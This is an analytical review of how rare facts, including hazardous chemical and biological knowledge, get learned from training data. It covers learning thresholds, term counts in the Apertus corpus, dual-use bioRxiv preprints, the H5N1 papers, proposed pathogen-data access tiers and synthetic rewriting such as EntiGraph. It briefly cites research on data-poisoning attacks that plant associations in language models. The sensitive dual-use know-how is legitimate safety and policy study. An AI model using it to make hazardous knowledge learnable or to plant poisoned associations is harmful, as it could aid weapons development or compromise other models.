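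Huang and colleagues note that further training can teach small models tasks that they failed to learn from a mixture. The threshold for learning depends on competition with other text, and fine-tuning an open-weight model on a concentrated set of documents removes most of that competition.

### The number of occurrences or their share

Kandpal and colleagues counted documents, but the quantity that matters in Gu and colleagues' theory is a fact's share of the corpus. When two models train on the same number of tokens, a fact that appears twice as often also has twice the share, so many experiments can't separate the effect of count from the effect of share.

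The clearest evidence that the biographies' share of the training data matters comes from a comparison in which Gu and colleagues held the number of occurrences constant. They trained the 70-million-parameter model with shares of 0.8, 0.4 and 0.2, doubling the length of training each time they halved the share, so each biography appeared about 400 times in every run. Accuracy fell from 87% to 40% to 0.5%.

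In another of their experiments, the 410-million-parameter model learned almost nothing from 1.28 million biographies at a ratio of 0.2, but it learned more when the researchers discarded some of them and repeated the rest more often. With 720,000 biographies left it scored 39.8% on the full set, but with 800,000 left it scored only 1.2%. A 10% difference in the frequency of each biography separated substantial learning from almost none. The experiment doesn't help to distinguish the effect of the number of times each biography appears from the effect of its share of the mixture, because both changed together. In practice, a developer who trims a specialist collection while keeping its share of the mixture constant makes the remaining documents easier to learn. Rewriting facts in a more compact form has a similar effect.

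Wei, Godbole and colleagues (2025), in *Hubble*, found evidence that a text's share of the training data affects memorisation even at much lower frequencies. They inserted book passages, biographies and test questions into web text, repeating each up to 256 times, and trained models with 1 billion and 8 billion parameters. With the same number of copies, models trained on 500 billion tokens memorised less than models trained on 100 billion. The larger models needed fewer copies to memorise a text. In *What Does Loss Optimization Actually Teach, If Anything?* (2026), models that continued training on new documents learned little or nothing about rarely mentioned entities. When a 1-billion-parameter model went through the documents 100 times, its factual recall peaked after three to five passes and then collapsed, even though its loss kept falling.

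There is also good evidence that the number of examples matters. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, found that about the same number of documents taught one simple association to models of 600 million to 13 billion parameters, although the largest trained on more than 20 times as much other text. *Data Value in the Age of Scaling* (2025) reaches a similar conclusion from theory. For mixtures of real text and synthetic text that lacks rare knowledge, it finds that the amount of data a model needs before it starts learning that knowledge is inversely proportional to the share of real text. On this account, a corpus that grows while its composition stays fixed eventually contains enough rare examples, but the condition doesn't include the size of the model.

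Part of the disagreement disappears when models and corpora grow together, as they did in Souly and colleagues' main experiment. In Gu and colleagues' power law, the required share falls as M^(−1.152). If the corpus grows in proportion to M, the required number of occurrences changes as M^(−1.152) × M = M^(−0.152). A model 20 times as large, trained on 20 times as much text, would then need about 63% as many occurrences, which is close to constant. This can't be the whole explanation, because Souly and colleagues also varied the text from half to double the usual amount for two model sizes, and the number of documents still mattered more than the share. However, they were teaching a single simple pattern, which takes far less capacity to learn than hundreds of thousands of separate biographies.

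Learning also depends on when examples appear in training, not just on their number or share of the data. Huang and colleagues gave models either one example in every batch or up to 100 examples in every hundredth batch, with equal totals, and found that models learned less well when the gaps were wide. Wei and colleagues found that 1-billion-parameter models had forgotten inserted text by the end of training if it appeared only in the first quarter. Text inserted only in the last quarter left a stronger trace than the same text spread throughout training.

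Gu and colleagues found similar trends with batches of 256, 512 and 1,024 sequences, and slightly better learning with the smaller batches at high ratios. This does not match Chang and colleagues' extrapolation, which suggested that larger batches would help.

If a corpus grows tenfold and its composition stays the same, each rare fact appears ten times as often but makes up the same share of the text. If learning depends on the number of appearances, accidental rarity protects less as developers collect more text. If it depends on share, a model of the same size gains little from the larger corpus. Even then, rarity offers limited protection, because developers usually train larger models when they have more text, and larger models can learn facts that make up a smaller share of it.

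The two views differ more when a corpus grows because unrelated text is added. Wei and colleagues recommend diluting a corpus this way to reduce memorisation of sensitive data. This should work for a model of fixed size if learning depends on the data's share of the corpus. But under the power law above, a model that grows as fast as its corpus needs slightly fewer occurrences than before, so dilution would not reduce memorisation.

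### From invented people to real text

The mixing ratios in the main experiments are far above any plausible share of hazardous text. Gu and colleagues note that Wikipedia supplied less than 0.1% of the training tokens for the OLMo 2 models. But ratios of 0.2 or 0.4 overstate the gap, because that share was split among hundreds of thousands of biographies. Some other experiments came closer to realistic proportions. In one, examples of finding the largest number in a list made up only about 0.01% of the training tokens, yet a 70-million-parameter model reached 60% accuracy on the task. In *Hubble*, all the inserted text together made up 0.08% of the smaller corpus. An 8-billion-parameter model could almost always supply a missing detail from a biography that had appeared 16 times if the prompt contained the rest of the biography, but it did much worse when given only the name.

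Nobody has run controlled experiments of this kind on models with hundreds of billions of parameters. Because of the cost of training, Gu and colleagues also did not repeat most of their runs with different random seeds.

Real knowledge is also less uniform than invented biographies, which probably explains why recall of it changes more gradually. In *Predictable Confabulations*, Smith, Shock and colleagues (2026) asked 38 released models for ten scholarly references on each of 24 topics, which ranged from fewer than 50 published works to millions. In automated checks of about 8,900 references, quality rose along a smooth S-shaped curve with the logarithm of model size and the logarithm of the number of works on the topic. These two quantities explained 60% of the variation among 16 models of 1 billion to 405 billion parameters. The smallest models were on the flat bottom of the curve and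 produced correctly formatted but invented references.

Smith and colleagues' curve resembles the one Li found for obscure facts, and it doesn't contradict the sharp thresholds. Gu and colleagues expect different kinds of knowledge to have different thresholds, which would make the jump less visible in a varied dataset even if each fact still had a sharp threshold. The average score on a benchmark with hundreds of questions could therefore rise gradually while a larger model learns, all at once, the few obscure details that a particular task depends on.

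## Chemical terms and biology papers: how much hazardous text there is

Very few of the people who argue that hazardous text is rare have measured how much there is. Most developers keep their training data secret, so outside researchers can measure it only in the corpora that open projects have published.

### Searching the Apertus corpus

The developers of Apertus, a family of Swiss AI models, made their training data public. *Getting Your Indices in a Row* (Altemir Mariñas, Sternfeld and colleagues, 2025) describes a full-text index of 8.6 trillion of the 15.2 trillion tokens in that data. The index lists every document that contains a given word or phrase. The largest earlier index of this kind covered about half as much text. Building and searching the new one took less than 0.1% of the computing power used to train the models, so a lack of computing power probably isn't what stops other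 developers from counting terms in their own data.

About 4.8 trillion of the indexed tokens came from English web pages that a classifier had rated at least mildly educational. About 3.6 trillion came from pages in other languages, and most of the rest was computer code.

Altemir Mariñas and colleagues searched for 17 chemical terms connected with weapons and found about 3 million English documents that contained at least one. Seven other languages bring the total to about 4.5 million. The English web pages took 143.7 hours to index at about 10,300 documents a second, which comes to roughly 5.3 billion documents, so about one in 1,800 contained a term. The researchers report counts rather than shares because they think the number of occurrences matters more for memorisation. The experiments with invented biographies only partly settle whether it does.

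These figures don't show how many documents explain how to do harm. Many of the chemicals have ordinary industrial uses, so their names appear in safety sheets, shipping rules, school textbooks and news reports about factory accidents. Common, widely known compounds had the highest counts, and the researchers expect most of those mentions to be unrelated to making weapons. Terms with hardly any use outside weapons were much rarer, but a substantial number of their appearances were in languages other than English, and a developer who checked only English text would miss those.

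The researchers had the same difficulty with a list of derogatory and violent language. Because the list includes words with everyday uses, such as "dying", it matched more than 1.2 billion English documents, over a fifth of the English text. Apertus still did well on tests of whether it produces toxic text.

A count of terms can also be too low. Chemicals have systematic names, trade names and abbreviations, and a search for one name misses pages that use another. The index left out more than 40% of the training data. Before training, the Apertus developers had removed toxic pages in nine languages, as well as text from websites that had opted out of crawling by AI companies. Another developer might have kept some of this material.

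A count of distinct pages would understate how often a model is trained on some of them, because the corpus contains repeats. The creators of one multilingual dataset in the corpus removed duplicates, then deliberately put back up to eight copies of good pages. About 68% of the documents in its European portion were duplicates.

### From mentions to instructions

Someone could estimate the number of instructions by reading a random sample of the documents that contain a term. Suppose a share q of them are instructions. The chance of finding none in a sample of n documents is

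(1 − q)ⁿ ≈ e^(−qn)

If q is the share of documents that contain instructions, the chance of finding none in n documents falls to 5% when qn is about 3. A reader who finds no instructions in 300 documents can therefore be fairly confident that q is below 3/300, or 1%. But 1% of 3 million documents is 30,000. To show that fewer than 1,000 contain instructions, the reader would have to go through about 9,000 documents without finding any.

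The difference matters for the rarity argument, because BLOOM's recall in the trivia tests was more than twice as high with 10,000 relevant documents as with 10. A sample of 300 that contains no relevant documents can't distinguish between these cases. Altemir Mariñas and colleagues do not report reading a sample.

In *Towards Safer Pretraining*, Mendu, Yenala and colleagues (2025) used a language model to label 3 million web pages from three sources of training data. They separated pages that promote or enable harm from pages that only discuss it, so a guide to committing fraud and an article about preventing it received different labels. Depending on the source, 2.1–4.1% of pages were harmful and 3.4–10.6% only discussed harmful topics. The study covered hate, self-harm, sexual content, misinformation and illegal activity. It had no category for biological or chemical weapons, so it supports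 the general distinction between mentioning a hazard and giving instructions, but gives no figure for those weapons.

Mendu and colleagues checked the labels against 491 pages that two experts had marked. The model was right about 87% of the pages it labeled harmful, and it found 79% of the harmful pages. These error rates are tolerable when several pages in a hundred are harmful, but not when the target is much rarer. Suppose that 1,000 of the 3 million English documents with a chemical term were instructions, and that a classifier caught 90% of them and wrongly flagged 1% of the others. It would flag 900 documents correctly and about 30,000 incorrectly. Someone would still have to read all of the roughly 31,000 flagged documents to know how many were instructions, though that is much easier than reading 3 million.

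The share of documents that a developer's biology filter catches is another rough measure. It has the same weakness, because the filter also catches harmless biology.

### How corpora grow

Any count goes out of date, because developers keep enlarging their corpora. Altemir Mariñas and colleagues give the sizes of several public ones:

| Corpus | Year of release | Tokens |
|---|---|---|
| C4 | 2020 | 156 billion |
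| The Pile | 2020 | 380 billion |
| RedPajama | 2023 | 1.4 trillion |
| OLMo 2 | 2024 | 4.6 trillion |
| Apertus | 2025 | 15.2 trillion |

The Apertus corpus is nearly 100 times the size of C4. Commercial developers use even more. Alibaba reported 18 trillion training tokens for its Qwen2.5 models in 2024 and 36 trillion for Qwen3 in 2025.

New crawls account for some of this growth. Common Crawl, a non-profit that copies a large part of the public web, is the main source for most public corpora. In *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content*, Visokay, Pan and colleagues (2026) analysed 71 Common Crawl snapshots from January 2019 to August 2026, about one every six weeks. A new snapshot repeats many old pages but also picks up pages that earlier ones missed.

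Many of the added pages no longer record what a person knew. Visokay and colleagues sampled 5.1 million pages and corrected for errors in the software that detects AI-written text. They estimate that in August 2026 about 24% of pages contained text that a language model had written or edited, compared with almost none before 2022. From early 2025 the share rose by about 8 percentage points a year. It was highest, at 27.5%, on the least connected sites, such as those of small businesses, local clubs and private individuals, and lowest, at 11.6%, on the most connected ones. An enthusiast's page with an obscure fact is likely to be on a poorly connected site, so a crawl of these sites adds fewer new rare facts than its size suggests, unless the people who use models to write their pages also supply the facts.

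Developers are also adding languages. Alibaba went from 29 languages in Qwen2.5 to 119 languages and dialects in Qwen3. It also used a model to extract text from PDF files, which simple web crawls handle badly. Technical manuals and scientific papers are usually published as PDFs.

Books and journals add text to training data that was never on an open web page. In June 2025 Harvard's library released a collection of nearly a million scanned public-domain books, about 242 billion tokens, which is larger than C4. That same month, a US court described Anthropic buying millions of printed books and scanning them for training. Informa, which owns the academic imprint Taylor & Francis, announced in May 2024 that it would give Microsoft access to its scholarly content. Such material could change how rare a technical fact is more than another web crawl would, because general web collections tend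 to be missing the same facts as each other.

Publishers can make some facts rarer in the next corpus by refusing to let AI developers use their text, though they usually do so because of copyright, not safety. The New York Times has blocked OpenAI's crawler, and Apertus's developers retroactively deleted text from sites that had opted out by January 2025.

### What biology papers contain

Scientific papers are a small part of all text but contain much of the detailed biology. The US National Science Foundation counted about 3.3 million science and engineering publications worldwide in 2022. If an average paper is 10,000 tokens long, a year's output is about 33 billion tokens, or 0.2% of the Apertus corpus. A developer could add several years of papers without making the corpus noticeably bigger.

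Piwowar and colleagues estimated in 2018 that 28% of all scholarly articles, and 45% of those published in 2015, were free to read. The share has probably grown, because funders increasingly require free access. Since July 2025 the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) has required papers from the research it funds to be free as soon as a journal publishes them. Biologists also post many papers as preprints, before any journal has reviewed them.

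In *The Biosecurity Blind Spot*, Sharma, Singh and colleagues (2026) looked for signs of dual-use content in this open literature. They collected the titles and abstracts of 52,713 papers posted in 2024 and 2025 on bioRxiv, the main preprint server for biology. A keyword search based on US and international control lists reduced these to 2,361, or 4.5%. The researchers then had GPT-4.1 score the abstracts of the 1,000 most recent papers from 0 to 5 on 17 criteria. Nine criteria came from the US definition of dual-use research of concern, three covered pathogens with enhanced pandemic potential, and the researchers devised the other five to detect overly specific technical detail. The model scored every paper three times, and the researchers flagged a paper if its average on any criterion was at least 3.

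GPT-4.1 flagged 232 of the 1,000 papers. It flagged 142 on the pandemic criteria, 114 on the dual-use criteria and 53 for technical detail, but only 13 on all three. If it had flagged the remaining papers from the keyword search at the same rate, the total would be about 550, or 1% of the original collection.

As a check, the researchers also scored 500 biology preprints that the keywords had not matched and 500 papers from a server that mostly covers other sciences. Both groups scored close to zero, so the model could tell relevant papers from irrelevant ones, but it is much less clear that it could identify which relevant papers were worrying. GPT-4.1 gave the papers selected by the keyword search an average score of 1.16 across all the criteria, while a second model, GPT-OSS 120B, gave them 0.19. With GPT-4.1, only eight of the 17 criteria were consistent enough between repeated runs to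 meet the usual minimum for exploratory work. The two least consistent were both among the five criteria about technical detail, which come closest to measuring whether a text gives instructions.

Sharma and colleagues did not have experts check the scores on a large scale, and they do not argue that the flagged papers are dangerous or that their authors were negligent. They also did not read the full texts, which contain the methods. A paper whose abstract scores 4 may describe methods that are useless to an attacker, while one with a harmless abstract may contain a detail an attacker could use. The study makes it hard to argue that dual-use biology is nearly absent from open text, but it doesn't show how much of that text would help anyone cause harm.

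### The dispute over the H5N1 papers

When scientists, journals and governments decide what to publish, they partly determine what later corpora can contain. The best-known dispute over such a decision began in 2011, when two research teams submitted papers about H5N1, a bird flu virus, to *Science* and *Nature*. In December, a board that advises the US government on biosecurity recommended that the journals publish the general conclusions but leave out the details that would let others repeat the work. In January 2012, flu researchers voluntarily paused this kind of research for about a year.

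Supporters of redaction argued that the details could help someone cause an outbreak, deliberately or by accident. Opponents argued that health officials and vaccine researchers needed the results to recognise dangerous changes in the virus. There was also no system for passing the omitted details to people with a good reason to see them. In February, participants at a World Health Organization meeting favoured publishing the papers in full after a delay. The US board reviewed revised versions in March and changed its recommendation, unanimously for one paper and by 12 votes to 6 for the other. The Dutch government required an export licence for the paper from the Netherlands and granted it in April. Both papers were in print by the end of June.

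The people involved were thinking about human readers, since large language models did not exist yet. But their decision also affects every corpus that includes the two journals, and later articles that build on the papers. If the journals had left the details out, later corpora would have lacked them until someone repeated the work or leaked it. The dispute also led to many news reports and policy essays that mention the virus without describing any method, and a keyword search would count those too.

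### Restricting new data before release

In February 2026 a group of researchers proposed a system that could have handled such a case. *Biological data governance in an age of AI* (Bloomfield, Black and colleagues, 2026) proposes that governments and research funders restrict access to a narrow set of new data about pathogens. *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern* (Bloomfield, Berke and colleagues, 2026) describes the system in more detail. The system sorts data into five Biosecurity Data Levels (BDLs), according to how much the data would help an AI model acquire dangerous abilities.

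| Level | Kind of data | Proposed access |
|---|---|---|
| BDL-0 | Nearly all biological data | Open |
| BDL-1 | General genetic and structural data on viruses of animals, plants and other complex organisms | Managed access, with logs and download limits |
| BDL-2 | Data on certain traits of viruses that could cause pandemics in animals | Users whose identity has been verified |
| BDL-3 | Data on the most worrying traits of viruses likely to infect people | Approval of the intended use, in a secure computing environment |
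| BDL-4 | Data on variants of potential pandemic viruses that are more dangerous than the natural forms | Screening in advance, with the closest monitoring |

In this kind of secure environment, researchers send their programs to the data, and only results that pass a check can leave. Medical researchers already use such systems for health records. For the most hazardous data, Bloomfield and colleagues would also stop researchers from taking out the weights of models trained there.

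The proposal mainly concerns specialised models that learn from genetic sequences and laboratory measurements, not chatbots that learn from web pages. Jassi Pannu of Johns Hopkins University, one of its authors, made this point in Axios' *AI's big biosecurity blind spot*. The reasoning is the same as for text, and some direct evidence shows that missing data limits these models. The developers of ESM3 and Evo 2 left out certain virus data, and both models did worse on virus-related tasks. When other researchers fine-tuned Evo 2 on some of the missing data, it improved.

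Bloomfield and colleagues acknowledge a weakness in their scheme, which assumes that a model needs data closely related to the ability in question, above all measurements of what genetic differences do. But some models already use genetic sequences alone to predict how well viruses will fare. If models can infer the rest from data in the lower tiers, restricting the upper tiers will achieve less, and the researchers accept that they would then have to revise the tiers.

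According to the *Science* article by Bloomfield and colleagues, more than 100 researchers endorsed a broad appeal for controls on access to data after a conference marking 50 years since the Asilomar meeting on genetic engineering. The authors, four of whom had joined the appeal, later developed it into the specific five-tier proposal. Axios reported that the researchers had endorsed the framework itself, but their endorsement shows support only for some restriction, not for the five tiers.

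### What the restrictions would cost

Most biologists would notice little change, since BDL-0 covers the vast majority of data. Euronews (2026) also reported that the restrictions would affect only a small fraction of biological datasets. Most of the extra work would fall to virologists, who would have to classify their data before collecting it, wait for a committee to confirm the level, and apply for access to other people's results. Bloomfield and colleagues mention that NIH committees can take months to decide on requests for human genetic data, and that researchers find some of the decisions arbitrary. Bloomfield's group therefore wants an independent Pathogen Data Board to write clear rules, with guaranteed deadlines and a right of appeal. Secure environments with enough computing power to train AI models are also expensive, so the group asks Congress to pay for a shared one.

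The proposal would be hardest to carry out during an outbreak, because it would lift restrictions on data about a spreading disease and someone would have to decide when to do so. In *Would data access controls have slowed the COVID-19 response?* (2026), a University of Virginia researcher who admires the proposal applies it to the start of the COVID-19 pandemic. Scientists shared the first genome of the virus on 10 January 2020, and vaccine developers were using it and related findings before the World Health Organization declared a pandemic in March. Under the new rules, a panel would have had to decide whether to release much of this research before anyone knew how serious the disease was. Even a short delay could have held up vaccines and tests. An automatic exemption would avoid this, but it would also release the data when many laboratories were producing more of it.

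Another objection is that data already on the web cannot be recalled. Bloomfield and colleagues accept this and would restrict only newly created data. Anyone could still fine-tune a model on the older data, and a country that stayed outside the system could publish new data for the whole world. The proposal is therefore worthwhile only if some important data has yet to be created.

### Whether the important datasets exist

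The US National Academies' *The Age of AI in the Life Sciences* (early 2025) reviewed what biological AI tools could contribute to three kinds of harm. The committee found that the tools could already design simple molecules such as toxins, though it expected any resulting harm to stay local. It named insufficient data and the complexity of the biology among the main limits on using the tools to make existing pathogens more harmful. It found no tool capable of designing a new virus from scratch and knew of no dataset that could train one. It added that physically producing any such design remained a major barrier.

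This is the strongest form of accidental rarity, because nobody has the data yet. But the committee's finding describes what was known at the time. In September 2025, King and colleagues reported using models trained on genetic sequences to design new bacteriophages, which are viruses that infect only bacteria. The sequence data was already available, so a lack of specialised datasets is not always a limit. Bacteriophages are far simpler than the viruses that cause human pandemics, though, so the result doesn't refute the committee's point about complex viruses. The researchers also still had to make and test their designs in a laboratory.

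The National Academies committee was sceptical about restricting data, arguing that nobody can tell in advance which data points would give a model a dangerous ability without also giving it a useful one. For example, a model that can predict whether a virus used to deliver a vaccine is harmless has learned something about what makes viruses harmful. The committee concluded that the main option would be to exclude large amounts of data from training, which would probably hinder research and would be impractical. The BDL proposal avoids part of this criticism because it restricts who can use a narrow set of data and still lets approved researchers train models on it. The two positions are also closer than they look. Fuller (2025), in *AI Tools Can Enhance U.S. Biosecurity*, names the microbiologist Michael Imperiale as co-chair of the committee, and he co-wrote the *Science* article a year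 later.

Instead of restrictions, the committee recommended an "if-then" strategy. US agencies would track which biological datasets exist, and if a certain kind appeared, they would test whether AI models had gained the corresponding ability. The committee reasoned that this would give early warning, because models can't learn the ability until large, well-organised datasets exist. It also urged the government to fund new AI-ready biological datasets to support medicine and American competitiveness, and these may include some of the datasets that agencies would be watching for.

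## Synthetic text: 265 books turned into 455 million tokens of training data

When a fact is too rare for a model to learn, a developer can have another model write more text about it. Yang, Band and colleagues (2024) demonstrated this in *Synthetic Continued Pretraining*. They expanded 1.3 million tokens of little-known articles and short books into 455 million tokens of synthetic data, which they used to teach a small model much of what the originals contained.

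They expect developers to need such methods increasingly. Large models already know most common facts, so further progress depends on niche text that is in private collections or appears online only once or twice. If they are right, developers have an ordinary commercial reason to make rare text learnable.

### Why one reading teaches little

What a model learns from one exposure to a fact fades as training continues, and if the fact appears too rarely to reach the learning threshold, that learning never builds up. A single document also presents each fact in only one way, and a model trained on "A is B" often fails to learn that B is A.

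Yang and colleagues compare linear algebra with a new area of mathematics that only a few textbooks cover. Models learn linear algebra easily because the web has lecture notes, forum answers and computer programs that use the same ideas in different ways. A model trained only on the textbooks about the new area will probably learn little, even if those books are complete and correct.

After the researchers trained a model repeatedly on the original articles and books, it answered questions about them less accurately than before, even though they had tuned the number of passes. They suggest that heavy training on such a narrow set of texts damaged the model's general command of English, and that seeing each fact in only one form taught it little.

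### How EntiGraph expands a document

The source texts came from QuALITY, a reading-comprehension test. It has 265 articles and short books, from science fiction to journalism, averaging about 5,000 tokens. Each comes with 10 to 20 four-option multiple-choice questions. The researchers added the title and author to each of the 4,609 questions so that it made sense without the text. GPT-4 got 51.3% right from memory and 86.1% with the article in front of it, so the material was obscure enough for the experiment.

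The method, EntiGraph, has two steps. First, GPT-4 Turbo reads a document and lists the notable people, places, concepts and other entities in it. Then it receives the document again, along with two or three of those entities, and discusses how they are related in the text. Each discussion becomes a new training document.

The variety comes from the number of entity combinations. A story with 30 entities has 435 pairs and 4,060 groups of three, and each one leads the generator to write about the story from a different angle. The method produced about 350 synthetic tokens for every source token, or 1.7 million per article.

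They then trained Llama 3 8B, an open-weight model from Meta, on the synthetic text. This step, called continued pretraining, further trains an existing model to predict the next token in new documents. They mixed in ordinary web text to preserve what the model had already learned.

### What the model learned

The model's accuracy on the 4,609 questions, which it answered without access to the source texts, rose from 39.5% to 56.2%. The researchers also trained models on random samples of the synthetic text and found that each doubling of the number of tokens, up to the full 455 million, raised accuracy by about the same number of percentage points.

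The original Llama model's score rose 20.9 points to 60.4% when a search system gave it passages from the source texts. Synthetic training raised the score by 16.7 points, 80% as much, even though the search system found the right article for 99.6% of questions. Combining the two methods raised the score to 62.6%.

A score of 56% overstates how much of the books' content the model knew, because guessing alone would get 25% and recognising the right option is easier than producing the answer. The researchers therefore also asked for summaries, giving only a title and author. When they requested more detail, the model trained on synthetic text included more of the important points and made only a few more false claims, while the model trained on the original texts mostly added false claims.

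GPT-4 Turbo is much stronger than Llama 3 8B, so its synthetic text might have included knowledge that wasn't in the books. Yang (2026), in *Continually Self-Improving AI*, tested this by using Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, a model about as capable as the one in training, to write the text instead. Accuracy was lower than with GPT-4 Turbo's text at every amount of text but rose at the same rate. With 334 million tokens, the trained model did better than GPT-4 Turbo had done from memory. The method also raised accuracy from 48.3% to 53.9% when applied to 15 lecture transcripts from technical courses.

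Synthetic text can contain mistakes. Yang and his collaborators checked 150 sentences that GPT-4 Turbo had written. About half were subjective. The source articles supported 94% of the factual sentences, but there were only about 70 of these, and the people checking them had developed the method. Yang notes that the source articles were fairly simple and that a generator may make more unsupported claims when it rewrites a complex research paper.

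Occasional mistakes may do little harm if most other passages about the same fact are correct, but a generator that misunderstands a technique is likely to repeat the error throughout. Even so, errors are a poor safeguard. The developers of the Deep Ignorance models failed to suppress knowledge even when they deliberately added false documents.

### Why plain paraphrase did worse

Yang and colleagues also tried a simpler method, asking GPT-4 Turbo to rephrase each article repeatedly. They stopped at 38 million tokens because accuracy was rising much more slowly than with EntiGraph. They attribute the slower improvement to a lack of diversity in the rephrased text.

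The wording of the paraphrases was probably not the problem. Yang measured how much of the synthetic text repeated short sequences from the source. For four-token sequences, the overlap was 3.0% for the paraphrases and 3.7% for EntiGraph, so the paraphrases copied no more of the source's wording at that length. But a paraphrase usually keeps the original's order and emphasis, whereas EntiGraph has the generator connect things the author may never have discussed together.

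Training on paraphrased text can still work better than repeating the original. The Chinese company Moonshot AI rewrote factual text to train the model described in *Kimi K2* (2025). According to an online summary, *kimi K2*, accuracy on SimpleQA was 23.8% when the model trained repeatedly on the original text and 28.9% when it trained on ten rewritten versions.

### Details that rewriting leaves out

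Ordinary rewriting also loses facts, because the generator selects what to include. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) at Tencent studied this in *AFCS* using Wikipedia articles. They examined 200 lost facts and found that the generator often left out minor people and places, skipped table rows, and reduced exact dates to years. In articles with at least 100 facts, WRAP, a standard rewriting method, kept only 61% of them. Precise technical values also often appear in tables and lists, so this kind of rewriting may lose the details that matter most in practice.

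Their alternative extracts individual facts, checks each against the source, and then has the generator write summaries, paraphrases, continuations and questions around the chosen fact. It extracted 312.7 million facts from about 6.7 million articles. In a sample, 85% of the facts were preserved in the synthetic text, compared with 73% for WRAP and 77% for Nemotron-CC, another standard method.

Wang and colleagues then trained copies of a 7-billion-parameter OLMo model on 20 billion tokens from each method. They tested them on PopQA, a set of factual questions that they grouped by how many people viewed the relevant Wikipedia page each month:

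| Monthly page views | Before training | WRAP | Nemotron-CC | AFCS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 100 | 25.1% | 32.5% | 32.5% | 38.2% |
| 100 to 1,000 | 11.6% | 14.7% | 14.7% | 20.6% |
| 1,000 to 10,000 | 19.6% | 22.0% | 23.7% | 26.1% |
| Over 10,000 | 50.6% | 48.7% | 51.1% | 49.9% |

All three methods helped with obscure subjects and made little difference to popular ones. Selecting individual facts helped most, which fits the idea that rare details need deliberate attention. The models still knew few difficult facts, and their accuracy on SimpleQA Verified rose only from 4.0% to 6.2%. The researchers used only English Wikipedia and did not test scientific papers.

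They also tried an adapted version of EntiGraph, which scored 23.5% on PopQA overall, barely above the untrained model's 23.1% and well below their own method's 29.8%. One likely reason is that the adapted version produced much less text per source. Its budget of 20 billion tokens for 6.7 million articles came to about 3,000 tokens per article, compared with 1.7 million per book in the original EntiGraph experiment. The success with 265 books is therefore weak evidence of what a light rewrite of an entire corpus would achieve.

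Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2026), in *Data-efficient pre-training by scaling synthetic megadocs*, made rewritten text more useful for training by making the documents longer. They trained 300-million-parameter models on 200 million tokens of web text and up to 32 rewrites of each page. Shuffling the rewrites in as separate documents helped as much as having 1.48 times as much real text, and more rewrites seemed unlikely to help further. Joining all the rewrites of a page to the original raised the figure to 1.64. Inserting explanations of how each part of a page leads to the next raised it to 1.80.

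These figures come from how well the models predicted web text in general, so they don't show whether the models learned rare facts better. The rewrites averaged 708 tokens, compared with 1,243 for the original pages, and Kim and colleagues describe the rewrites as generally less detailed. That agrees with the omissions Wang and colleagues found.

### What a rewrite can add

EntiGraph can state what a document only implies, though it is not meant to add facts. Suppose one chapter of a canal's history names the engineer who designed a lock, and another describes how the lock failed in a flood. The generator can write that the engineer's lock failed in the flood. A model that had memorised the two chapters separately might not connect the two facts.

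Yang and colleagues built a simple mathematical model of this process. They treat a source as a network of entities in which each has stated links to λ others on average. A language model trained directly on the source memorises only those links. The generator repeatedly picks two entities, looks for a chain of links from the first to the second, and writes out the connection if there is one. For a large network, the share of all pairs that the language model eventually knows approaches

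C = (1 − ρ)²

where ρ is the smallest number between 0 and 1 that satisfies ρ = e^(λ(ρ − 1)).

With three links per entity, ρ is about 0.06 and C is about 88%, but with 1.2 links per entity, ρ is about 0.69 and C is about 10%. Rewriting can therefore nearly complete a well-connected source, but a sparse one stays mostly disconnected however much text the generator writes.

The calculation leaves out the generator's knowledge, which could supply some missing links. If a fact is in neither the source nor the generator's memory, it stays missing unless the generator infers or guesses it. For example, no one would have learned to shorten the laser's electrical lead from rewritten versions of the journal articles about it.

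EntiGraph also works on one document at a time, so it doesn't collect facts scattered across several. Some newer methods do combine documents. Wang and colleagues' Synthesize-on-Graph gives the generator related material from different sources. Yang describes another method, in which a generator learns from pairs of similar documents in a corpus and then writes new documents, without help from a stronger model. It closed up to 60% of the gap between training on a fixed corpus and having unlimited new text. That result is about general prediction and doesn't show how often such methods assemble a scattered fact correctly.

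### Rewriting by the trillion tokens

Developers now rewrite text on a very large scale. *Arcee Trinity Large Technical Report* (Sirovatka, Jaghouar and colleagues, 2026) describes an open-weight model with 400 billion parameters, trained on 17 trillion tokens. Its developers and their data supplier, DatologyAI, produced more than 8 trillion synthetic tokens, about 6.5 trillion of them by rephrasing web text. Researchers can use FinePhrase, a dataset of 486 billion synthetic tokens from *How Can We Synthesize High-Quality Pretraining Data?* (2026).

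DatologyAI's *BeyondWeb* (2025) found that the benefits were similar across different families of rewriting model and that good results did not necessarily require enormous computing power. The company sells data preparation, so it has an interest in the method looking practical, but Yang's result with a small generator supports the same conclusion.

These systems also process technical text. *K2-Horizon* (2026) describes how the model's developers search their special collections of papers and code by keyword when they create training tasks. They base the tasks on real data but often do not verify the final answers.

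Most of this rewriting is much lighter than EntiGraph. Moonshot rewrote its factual text at most twice, according to *How Rewriting Training Data Improved Kimi K2's Performance* (2025). A few extra versions of a rare technical document could help a large model that was already close to learning it, but would probably make little difference to a small one.

### Whether a rare document gains from it

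Rewriting an entire corpus makes each fact appear more often, but it also adds text about other things. The experiments with invented biographies showed that a fact's share of the training data can matter as much as how often it appears.

Suppose a developer selects a share s of the corpus, writes G new versions of every selected document, and keeps all the originals. If the new versions are as long as the originals, the corpus grows by a factor of 1 + Gs. If a detail in a selected document survives in a share c of the new versions, it appears 1 + Gc times as often. Its share of the corpus changes by a factor of

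(1 + Gc) / (1 + Gs)

If a developer selects half the corpus and adds four new versions of each selected document, a detail that survives in 60% of the new versions appears 3.4 times as often, but its share of the training data rises by only 13%. If it survives in 30% of them, its share falls by 27%. A detail in a document that the developer did not select loses two-thirds of its share. However many versions the developer adds, a detail in a selected document gains share only if its survival rate is higher than the fraction of the corpus selected. Shorter rewrites lower the survival rate needed. If they were as short as those in Kim and colleagues' experiment, the share in the first example would rise by about 59%.

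So the developer's choice of what to rewrite matters a great deal. *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training* (2025) compares rewriting web pages in the style of Wikipedia to aggressive data filtering. A developer who prefers clear, informative writing may pass over an enthusiast's badly formatted page and select an equally obscure scientific paper. Selecting for quality could therefore reduce the share of some rare technical documents and increase that of others, without anyone considering whether they were hazardous.

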